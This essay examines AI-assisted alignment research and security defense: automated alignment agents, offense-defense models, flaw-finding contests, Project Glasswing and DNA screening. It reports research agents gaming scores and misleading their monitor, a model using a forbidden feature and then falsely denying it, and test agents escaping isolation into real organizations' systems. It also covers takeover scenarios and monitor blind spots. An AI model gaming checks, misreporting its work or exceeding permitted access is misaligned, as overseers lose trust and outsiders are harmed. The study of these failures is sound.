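Anthropic's second experiment, published in August 2026, came closer to the work of making a model safe. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of bad behavior that public tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model.

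An agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper about its proposed method, and submitted its code to a monitor. The monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, could reject code that broke the rules. If it approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, and separate software scored the result. The agent kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The measure was the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the new training closed. Each failure had several tests, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests but only 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 55%, while the geometric mean is

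(0.80 × 0.80 × 0.05)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 32%.

By this measure, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the retrained models did better in almost all the Petri audits.

Anthropic says the agents achieved this without degrading the models' capabilities, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The reward-hacking method, which had the best safety result, lowered its model's school mathematics score by 10 points. Chen and colleagues used a check to reject methods that harmed capabilities, but their samples were so small that it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. They acknowledge that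 the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capabilities are unchanged.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which is a more informative result.

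In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent could only create training data, and it aimed to improve the model's behavior in Petri audits on all ten failures at once. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

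This is the closest an AI has come to aligning its own successor, but it doesn't mean that the two versions were almost equally safe. The agent had worked to improve the same audit scores that the team reported, and the audits covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues list further limits. Public tests and audits only approximate behavior in real use, and the team didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive later training on other tasks. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers could try far fewer methods in the same time.

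After the main runs, an automated review found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 transcripts (2.4%). In most, an agent resubmitted earlier work, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the tests too closely or described their plans misleadingly to get them past the monitor. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best came from a cheating attempt.

### Whether the experiments need agents

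The table compares a narrow tool, confined general models and agents on the same questions. The entries are editorial judgments based on these studies.

| Tool | What it can propose | What people must still judge | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (narrow) | Nothing: it detects one property that people have chosen | Whether their examples represent that property well | It misses the property in an unfamiliar situation |
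| Activation oracle or autoencoder (confined general model) | Explanations of what a model's activations represent | Whether an explanation is true | People believe an invented explanation |
| Petri (general models as auditor and judge) | Scenarios and scores | Whether the scenarios resemble real use | The tested model behaves well only because it recognizes a test |
| Research agent | Methods, experiments and training data | Whether the score measures the right thing, and whether a gain is real | The agent games the score or puts a flaw into the next model |

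None of the tools in the first three rows can take an alignment failure and return a tested method for reducing it. People could do that themselves with a confined general model that writes code on request, but they would work more slowly. At eight hours per idea, a researcher would need 30 working weeks to try 150 ideas for one failure, while the agents needed two days at most. But a good researcher might need fewer attempts, and people could also run a conventional program that tries many variations automatically.

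Wen and colleagues have some early evidence that autonomy helped the agents. The agents did worse when the team made them follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing than when they could choose their own next step. Given that choice, they often ran a small test of an idea before committing to a full experiment. An agent could also read the records of a failed run, find the fault and try again, whereas a search program given only the score might abandon a good idea. These observations come from development runs that the team didn't repeat at full scale.

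A better test would give human researchers the same general model to use as a coding assistant, let them revise their ideas, and compare their results with the agents' on tests neither group had seen. Neither experiment did this, so the results show that general agents can do this work quickly and cheaply, but not yet that the work requires them.

The agents' tasks were also unusually suitable because Anthropic chose ones with a numerical score, which Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research. Chen and colleagues argue that such work is safer to automate because an objective test decides whether a method works. Bowkis and colleagues warn that without such a test, reviewers may share the mistakes they are meant to catch. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to move from inventing methods to designing good measures. People would have to do most of that design work themselves, and an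 agent that tries hundreds of methods will find any weakness in a measure much sooner than a person who tries four.

A misaligned agent that writes training data for its successor might pass on its flaws, whereas a probe or an oracle can mislead its user but can't change the model it describes. Anthropic relied heavily on its own models to protect against this. Claude proposed the methods, approved the code, reviewed the transcripts for cheating, and acted as both auditor and judge in Petri, so all these checks may miss the same problems.

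Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. Other models may not reveal cheating this way. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a programming feature its instructions had forbidden and added a line claiming it hadn't. Its written output contained no plan to deceive, but the autoencoder's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. An interpretability assistant could therefore help people supervise research agents, but at 500 tokens per activation, they could check only small parts of an agent's work.

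## Whether many routes of attack call for a general defender

A company that aligned all its own models would still have to withstand AI that other people control. An attacker with a general agent could try hacking, disease, sabotage or persuasion, and would need only one to work, so the defender has to stop them all, including attacks nobody has foreseen. Since a narrow tool blocks only the kind of attack its makers had in mind, some people conclude that only a general defender can hold off a general attacker.

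*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a home. The guard can't just wait for a burglar, because another AI might cut off the power or destroy the guard's processor with a laser. To protect the home, the guard would have to monitor and control a huge part of the world outside it. This should also worry people who want a general defender, since a guard with that much control would be as dangerous as most attackers.

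### The arithmetic

Suppose there are 100 independent routes of attack and each has a 1% chance of being open. The chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%.

If defenders cut the chance for each route to 0.1%, the total falls to about 10%.

Routes are independent if finding one open doesn't change the chance that the others are open, but this is often not the case. If the same software protects all 100 routes, they may open and close together. The chance that any is open is then only 1%, but an attacker who gets in can use every route. At the other extreme, if 99 guards rotate among 100 doors, each door is unguarded only 1% of the time, yet one is always unguarded. The chance that at least one route is open can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, so at 0.1% per route it is at most 10%, however the failures are related.

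Suppose every attack must also pass a shared barrier that fails 10% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the routes. The risk drops from the original 63% to about 6%, which is lower than the defenders achieved by making every route ten times safer. The risk falls this far because the barrier either fails for every attack or stops them all. If it failed separately for each route, the risk would be about 10% again. If the risk is 6% each year and the years are independent, it accumulates to about 46% over ten years.

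### Many narrow tools

These figures are the same whether one AI closes 100 routes or 100 tools close one each. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) propose separate defenses for computers, disease and physical infrastructure. Such a collection can be as broad as a general defender if its tools can together find every route.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model defenders who repeatedly test a system and repair what they find. They assume that in every round, each attack that still works has at least a probability *ε* of discovery, that repairs succeed, and that later changes don't undo them. With *N* possible attacks at the start, the chance that any still works after *t* rounds is at most

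*N* × (1 − *ε*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

This bound doesn't require independence. If *N* is 100 and *ε* is 5%, the defenders need 180 rounds to get below 1%. With 10,000 routes of attack, they need 270. Multiplying the number of routes by 100 therefore requires only 50% more rounds, so the number of routes alone is a weak reason to want a general defender.

A stronger reason is that *ε* may be zero for some attacks. If no tool in the collection can detect a certain kind of attack, more testing won't find it. Majumdar and Chavan also consider systems in which new attacks keep becoming possible, for example because a chatbot can hold longer conversations. Defenders may then eventually block each attack but still be vulnerable to at least one at any given moment.

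A general defender would face the same endless list of possible attacks, though it might recognize new kinds sooner. It could also create new routes of attack. According to *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), each AI system a company adds may be harder to defend than the last, because attackers, unlike defenders, can concentrate on one entry point.

### What happens when both sides invest more

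AI will help attackers and defenders search at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled such a contest over software with *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and repairs *D*. The attacker can then expect to hold

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

flaws that the defender has missed. The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws. Its last column adds a limit that isn't in their model, a defensive tool that can't recognize 20 of the flaws.

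| Flaws each side has the effort to find | Attacker's usable flaws if the defender can find all 100 | Attacker's usable flaws if the defender can find only 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

When both sides make little effort, they tend to find different flaws, so extra effort by both helps the attacker. Once the defender starts to run out of flaws to repair, extra effort helps the defender instead. The blind spot makes no difference until the defender has found 80 flaws. A narrow tool could therefore match a general one for years, then stop improving just when the defender should have started to win.

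Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this reversal in conflicts that meet certain conditions, including that defenders can cover every point of attack and that fully covering a point stops an attack there. They don't rule it out in other conflicts. France didn't extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Missile defense may never reach the reversal, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting and the defender fires one at every missile, an average of one missile gets through in an attack of 10, and ten get through in an attack of 100.

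Software looks more promising if defenders find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Defenders also benefit if both sides use similar tools and so discover the same flaws. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites researcher Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably create more products to defend, and more complex ones, even as it helps people design safer systems.

### Barriers, and people who combine the tools

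Some defenses work even when no one foresaw the route of attack. A hospital with offline backups can restore its records whether a hacker, a dishonest employee or a fire destroyed them. A laboratory that keeps dangerous samples behind a mechanical lock doesn't need to know how an intruder got past the cameras. Strict access limits reduce what an attacker can do with any stolen password. These measures don't prevent every harm, since a backup can't make stolen records private again.

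A shared barrier can also have a flaw that nobody knew about. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found flaws in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed as long as the methods have. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. In the first half of 2027, they plan to move their own systems to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

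This is good evidence that important routes of attack can go unforeseen, and that advanced models can help find them. It is weaker evidence that a general agent has to keep defending afterward, because the remedy is another barrier. The replacement also needs testing. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used a general model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era. The weakness affected no production system.

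People can cover some of the gaps between tools. A security officer might connect a strange login, a forged invoice and an unexpected visitor, even though a different tool reported each one. But people may be too slow. In the model from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI that speeds up attack and defense by the same factor mainly makes the same events happen sooner, so defenders who only keep pace may not reduce how often attackers exploit flaws. Defenders who wait for a person to approve every response will fall behind.

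Narrow software can respond quickly to simple signs of trouble, for instance by disconnecting any computer that starts encrypting thousands of files, though it will sometimes disconnect the wrong one. Having general agents does not guarantee a fast response either. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack on the AI company Hugging Face.

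### Whether defenders can copy an attacker's strategy

A general defender might not have to predict an attacker's strategy if it could use the same one. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that gains them about as much. For example, if unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest, people who form 99 groups that each do as well as the AI should keep about 99% of the influence.

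To copy what a general agent does, people would usually need an AI that can do the same things. Christiano considers a failure to align such AI the most important way the strategy-stealing assumption could be false. A society that chose to use only narrow tools would also lack an aligned AI that could copy the agent.

Several of the other failures he lists would remain even if people had a loyal general agent. An AI can threaten to release a plague that won't hurt it, but people can't credibly make the same threat. It can also try to change what people want, or take risks that people wouldn't accept. Filters, vaccines and limits on access help with some of these problems, but a more capable version of the attacking AI doesn't. Wei Dai, a commenter, added that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI that defers to them will repeat their mistakes.

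Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to be useful. He also points out that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic. His *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) argues that even good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because attack is easier and partly because people wouldn't trust the good ones enough. On that view, a general defender may be necessary but is far from sufficient.

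### Buterin's response to "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted and replied to a critique by Vitalik Buterin. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited power while everyone else's defenses hardly change, even though the scenario's world has cured cancer and aging by 2029.

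He considers three routes of attack. For airborne disease, he guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. For hacking, he expects developers to run the best flaw-finding AI on their software before they release it. For persuasion, he wants people, especially officials, to have an AI analyzer that is loyal to them and only slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them.

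Buterin says these defenses work only if the hostile AI doesn't already control every local security force, can't hack them all at once, and can't convince people that they don't need to defend themselves. He aims for deterrence rather than complete victory, and thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already has a powerful position. Otto and SammyDMartin describe a case in which deterrence wouldn't work. An AI that expects people to delete it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat.

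Buterin's air filters need no AI once people have installed them, but the analyzer would have to be a general model, and he expects "the world's second-strongest AI" to install much of the equipment. His essay is therefore an argument for several strong AI systems instead of one dominant one, and it only partly supports relying on narrow tools.

Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could defeat any particular plan, but fears that the leading AI would think of one the defenders had missed. He also doubts that anyone else would have a trustworthy AI that was nearly as capable. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lead might matter little when building physical infrastructure takes years. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the ratio between competitors stays constant if all their AI grows exponentially, but that a small lead widens if growth is faster than exponential.

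Another commenter, Abram Demski, warned that the defensive technology would come from AI, which could supply poor versions if it was misaligned. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list promising defenses and becoming suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo thought people would disagree about whether such an omission was sinister. This favors simple tools and early preparation. Engineers can test an air filter with harmless particles, whoever designed it, but they have no comparable test for whether an analyzer will stay honest when much depends on its advice.

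### Evidence that would favor one side

The historical record doesn't settle much. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) takes a reassuring view of new technology. The debate over his argument includes a graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no obvious long-term trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths don't measure the balance. A new weapon could make attacks much easier without raising the death rate, for instance if fear of retaliation kept anyone from using it.

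Trials in which general agents attack copies of real systems would be more informative, especially if the organizers recorded how each successful attacker got in. If most attackers used routes that an existing narrow tool could have closed had staff installed it in time, defenders would need faster installation rather than a more general AI. If most attackers combined routes in ways that no tool monitored, and general agents stopped the same attacks on identical copies, the case for a general defender would be much stronger. If the general agents also failed to stop these attacks, more of the money should go to barriers.

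*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests between attacking and defending AI agents. Attackers had no statistically significant advantage, even when the defenders had to keep their services running. But the rounds lasted only 15 minutes, and because both sides used agents, the contests don't show how narrow tools would have done.

Researchers could also increase both sides' effort in stages and count the flaws that only the attackers find at each stage. If the number rises and then falls toward zero, as in the middle column of the table, the defenders' tools are broad enough for that system. If it levels off well above zero, the tools have a blind spot, and researchers could then test whether a general model finds the flaws those tools miss.

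An experiment on persuasion could expose two groups of officials to a persuasive AI. One group would have the help of an analyzer from the previous generation. The other would have no analyzer but would have to wait a day and get a colleague's approval before any major decision. If the second group did as well as the first, officials could protect themselves with a rule instead of a general model, at least when a decision can wait a day.

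## Finding and repairing software flaws

Software security has more data comparing narrow tools with general models than any other kind of defense does. Finding and repairing a flaw takes five steps. Suppose a hospital's image viewer never checks whether a scan file's actual length matches its stated length, so a faulty file can corrupt the viewer's memory.

1. Find: a person or a tool notices the missing check.
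2. Confirm: an engineer runs an isolated copy of the viewer on a test file to show that the flaw is real.
3. Repair: a developer adds the check.
4. Test: the developer makes sure that the test file no longer does any harm and that the viewer still opens every valid scan.
5. Install: the viewer's maintainers release a new version, and hospitals put it on their machines.

The hospital is no safer until it has installed the repair.

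Engineers have long used narrow tools for part of this work. A fuzzer, for example, runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and records the ones that make it crash. A crash is good evidence that a flaw is real, so a fuzzer finds and confirms flaws at the same time, but it can't repair them.

### The DARPA final

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code and records of the seven finalists, which had beaten 35 other entrants. In the August 2025 final, the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on real open-source programs written in C and Java. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, most modeled on old ones. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A correct repair earned up to six points, compared with two for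 proving that a flaw existed, and inaccurate submissions lowered a team's score.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and repaired 25%. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws and 11 repairs, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 repairs. In a follow-up program that ended in March 2026, the teams found 83 flaws in real software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

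DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but a task could also be proving that a flaw existed or judging whether a warning was correct, so this isn't the average cost of a repair. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the teams' total spending as $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. The teams repaired 43 planted flaws, which works out to about $8,300 each. A single system might cost less, since the seven teams often did the same work.

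### How much the finalists relied on general models

All seven finalists used general language models, but for different jobs. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and had language models suggest starting inputs. Trail of Bits used conventional software wherever it could and mid-priced models for the rest. Theori let agents do as much as possible. About 94% of the spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

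Teams that spent more on language models generally finished higher, but reliability mattered more. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4, largely because its system kept working throughout the final. Two of its closest rivals stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large program filled their disks.

To see how much a narrow tool could have done, Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer without any language model on the 63 planted flaws. It found 34 of them, with 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated rules. The finalists found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed, mostly thanks to language models, which also wrote all their repairs. A strictly narrow approach could therefore have found about half the flaws and repaired almost none.

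Repairs were also harder to check than discoveries. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, proof of each flaw and asked it for a repair. It produced 53 repairs that passed every automatic test, but experts found 20 of them wrong. One common mistake was to cap the number of times a loop could run instead of correcting the error that made it endless. Another repair stopped a crash but gave the edges of images the wrong colors. Even the two highest-scoring teams got 16–21% of their repairs wrong. A formal specification could expose some of these mistakes, but most programs don't have one.

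### Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos

General models soon improved well beyond those in the contest. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in a benchmark called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws repaired in 2025.

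In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organizations early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software and important open-source programs for flaws. Mythos Preview is a general model that Anthropic did not train specifically for this task. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations.

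*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether access helped. It compares 13 large American firms in the project with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired them as quickly as before. Independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws, and who had worked only on the participating firms' code, reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The model therefore seems to have freed skilled people to search software that it hadn't reached.

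Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the participating firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, but only because the participating firms disclosed more flaws. The number of exploited flaws didn't change. Mosk's results are good evidence that the model helped firms find and repair flaws, but much weaker evidence that their customers were safer. Mosk also couldn't observe whether customers installed the repairs.

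Other companies offer similar help. Google has CodeMender, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, gives vetted security professionals versions of its models with fewer restrictions.

### Whether cheaper or specialized models find the same flaws

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mosk cites government tests that suggest otherwise. On one, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. That test measured the ability to show that a flaw is exploitable, though, and a model could be worse at exploiting flaws but equally good at finding them.

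Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that expertise built into the surrounding system matters more than the model. He founded AISLE, a company that sells such a system. Fort gave small, cheap models the pieces of code containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and they recovered much of Mythos's analysis. According to The Decoder, all eight models he tested spotted a memory error in the FreeBSD operating system.

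However, selecting the right piece of code is a large part of the work. A model that wrongly flags 2% of sound functions, the small units that make up a program, will look accurate on a single function but raise about 200 false alarms in a program of 10,000. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* repeated the FreeBSD test with the whole file instead of the relevant function. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the right function in seven of eight attempts, but only after naming a wrong one. GPT-5.4 succeeded twice and the best open-source model once. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, all three leading models it tested recognized the flaw. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six flaws linked to Mythos and also told them which file to search. GPT-5.5 found two and Claude Opus 4.7 found one.

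AISLE's own researchers later ran a larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), in which ten inexpensive models looked for 95 real flaws after being told which files to examine. With four attempts, the best model found 65, and all ten models together found 85. One attempt by each of the four best models found 68 on average, so using different models worked slightly better than repeating the best one. The models did worst on C, the language of much of the internet's basic software. A typical model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws but only 31% of those in C. The benchmark may favor inexpensive models, because it contains only flaws that AISLE's own AI had already found.

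These cheap models are still general models. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tests specialization more directly. A language model specialized for security classified 87.3% of code samples correctly, compared with 83.3% for the best general model. The published counts imply only 150 samples, so the gap is just six samples. The difference in false alarms may matter more. The specialized model wrongly flagged 7 of 72 sound samples, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 26. If that result holds up, specialized models could save reviewers a great deal of time, even without finding more flaws.

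The tests suggest that a defender who knows where to look often doesn't need the most capable model. They don't show that a narrow system could search a whole program as well as Mythos does.

### From finding flaws to repairing them

Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws its models find in open-source software. The table gives the totals it reported on November 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Number of flaws |
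|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired in a released version | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws had a released repair. In May the share was about 6% (97 of 1,596), according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

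Another count makes progress look slower. In Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counts 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so only about 4% were fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Garrity counted only entries that Anthropic's ledger labels "fixed", whereas the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The larger figure is therefore the better estimate of repairs. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about flaws, and that neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products.

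On either count, people now find flaws much faster than they repair them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that between early September and early November Anthropic added 11,813 candidates to its total, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity had warned that duplicates would increase, because the longer a report waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw.

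Human review is one bottleneck. In the six months to October, Anthropic reviewed about 6,000 candidates. At that rate, reviewing the other 31,590 in the table would take more than two and a half years, even if its models found nothing new. Anthropic therefore introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them.

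This moves the work to maintainers, many of whom lack the money and staff to do it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no security flaw. He confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to decide on the other nine. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high severity, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. KIberblick also runs a much smaller project that checks every finding before reporting it and supplies evidence. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the project's 120 findings, which suggests that better checking can lead to more repairs, although a small project can also choose easier cases.

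VulnCheck counted 93,450 publicly recorded software flaws in 2026, up to November 9. It credited Anthropic with finding 442 of them, about 0.5%, and attackers had exploited two of those. Garrity takes this as a sign that the findings matter less than Anthropic suggested. But a dangerous flaw that defenders repair before anyone exploits it also counts as unexploited, so the low number of exploited flaws could reflect either trivial discoveries or successful prevention.

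Defenders don't have long to finish the repairs. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) estimates that once one system can find and confirm flaws competently, public systems match it within seven months and models anyone can download match it after about ten. GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, came out four months after Glasswing's partners received Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Seven months after Glasswing's launch, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unrepaired.

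An even better flaw-finder would therefore do little for many open-source projects at present. They would gain more from tools that filter out false reports, write correct repairs or test repairs thoroughly. Narrow software can do much of the testing, but only general models have been shown to write repairs for a wide range of programs. *Code-Augur* (2026) suggests another way to get more from each discovery. Its tool, which also uses general models, records what it learns as rules that stay with the program and can catch similar mistakes in later versions. In one trial, the tool found a flaw that Mythos had reported, at a cost of $1.39.

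### A repair that existed before the discovery

The US government had published the post-quantum standards before Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, so developers already had a replacement. It still has to be installed in a vast number of systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, starting with their most critical systems. They had expected the switch to take several years. They told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public, and on December 2 the government urged a faster switch. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle supported that call, according to OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

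Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies won't publish their methods. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to repeat the work, but it also keeps outsiders from judging how much of the discovery the models made themselves, or whether a specialized tool could have made it. Either way, organizations that had already switched to the new standards were protected from these weaknesses without any AI.

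### When the agents reached real systems

Using general agents for security work can also create new dangers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported on a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. In three incidents, models reached the internet and entered the systems of three real organizations. According to TechSpot, the incidents involved six runs using Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

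That is about one run in 23,500, or roughly 43 in a million. The rate for ordinary defensive work could be much lower, because Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it builds into its released models. It had also told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. In its alignment assessment that month, it judged the models' behavior misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. METR, which evaluates AI models, has since agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic had earlier said that only its most recent model recognized that a target was real and stopped without prompting, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three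 companies*. That may be progress, but Anthropic cautioned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

Other testers had similar problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online after the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* recounts how an OpenAI test agent broke out of its isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems.

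A fuzzer on an isolated machine poses no such risk. A general model that receives only source code and has no network connection poses much less risk than an agent on the internet, and it can still find and repair many flaws. Defenders who use a model this way have to verify the isolation themselves, because in Anthropic's tests the instructions were wrong about the network connection, and so were the people who wrote them.

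## Defending against engineered pathogens

Health agencies cannot protect people from a new virus as quickly as software maintainers can send a repair to millions of machines, so biological defense has several stages. Suppliers can refuse to make dangerous DNA, health agencies can detect an outbreak early, scientists can develop vaccines and drugs, and people can make it harder for a disease to spread.

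### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a sequence the customer specifies. Many of these companies use software to compare each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. If there is a close match, an expert reviews the order and the customer.

Screening sequences is a narrow job, and narrow software does it well when the threat is already known. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers of screening tools a set of sequences without revealing which ones were dangerous. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and had an accuracy above 97%.

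AI makes screening harder because it can design proteins that aren't in any database. A Microsoft-led team published a test of this in *Science* in October 2025. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a member of the team, explains in *The Paraphrase Project* that they used openly available design software to create variants of proteins of concern, and that existing screening tools couldn't detect them reliably. Thousands of variants got through, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The team then worked with the industry to develop and install patches. Donlon reports that in a second trial the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences.

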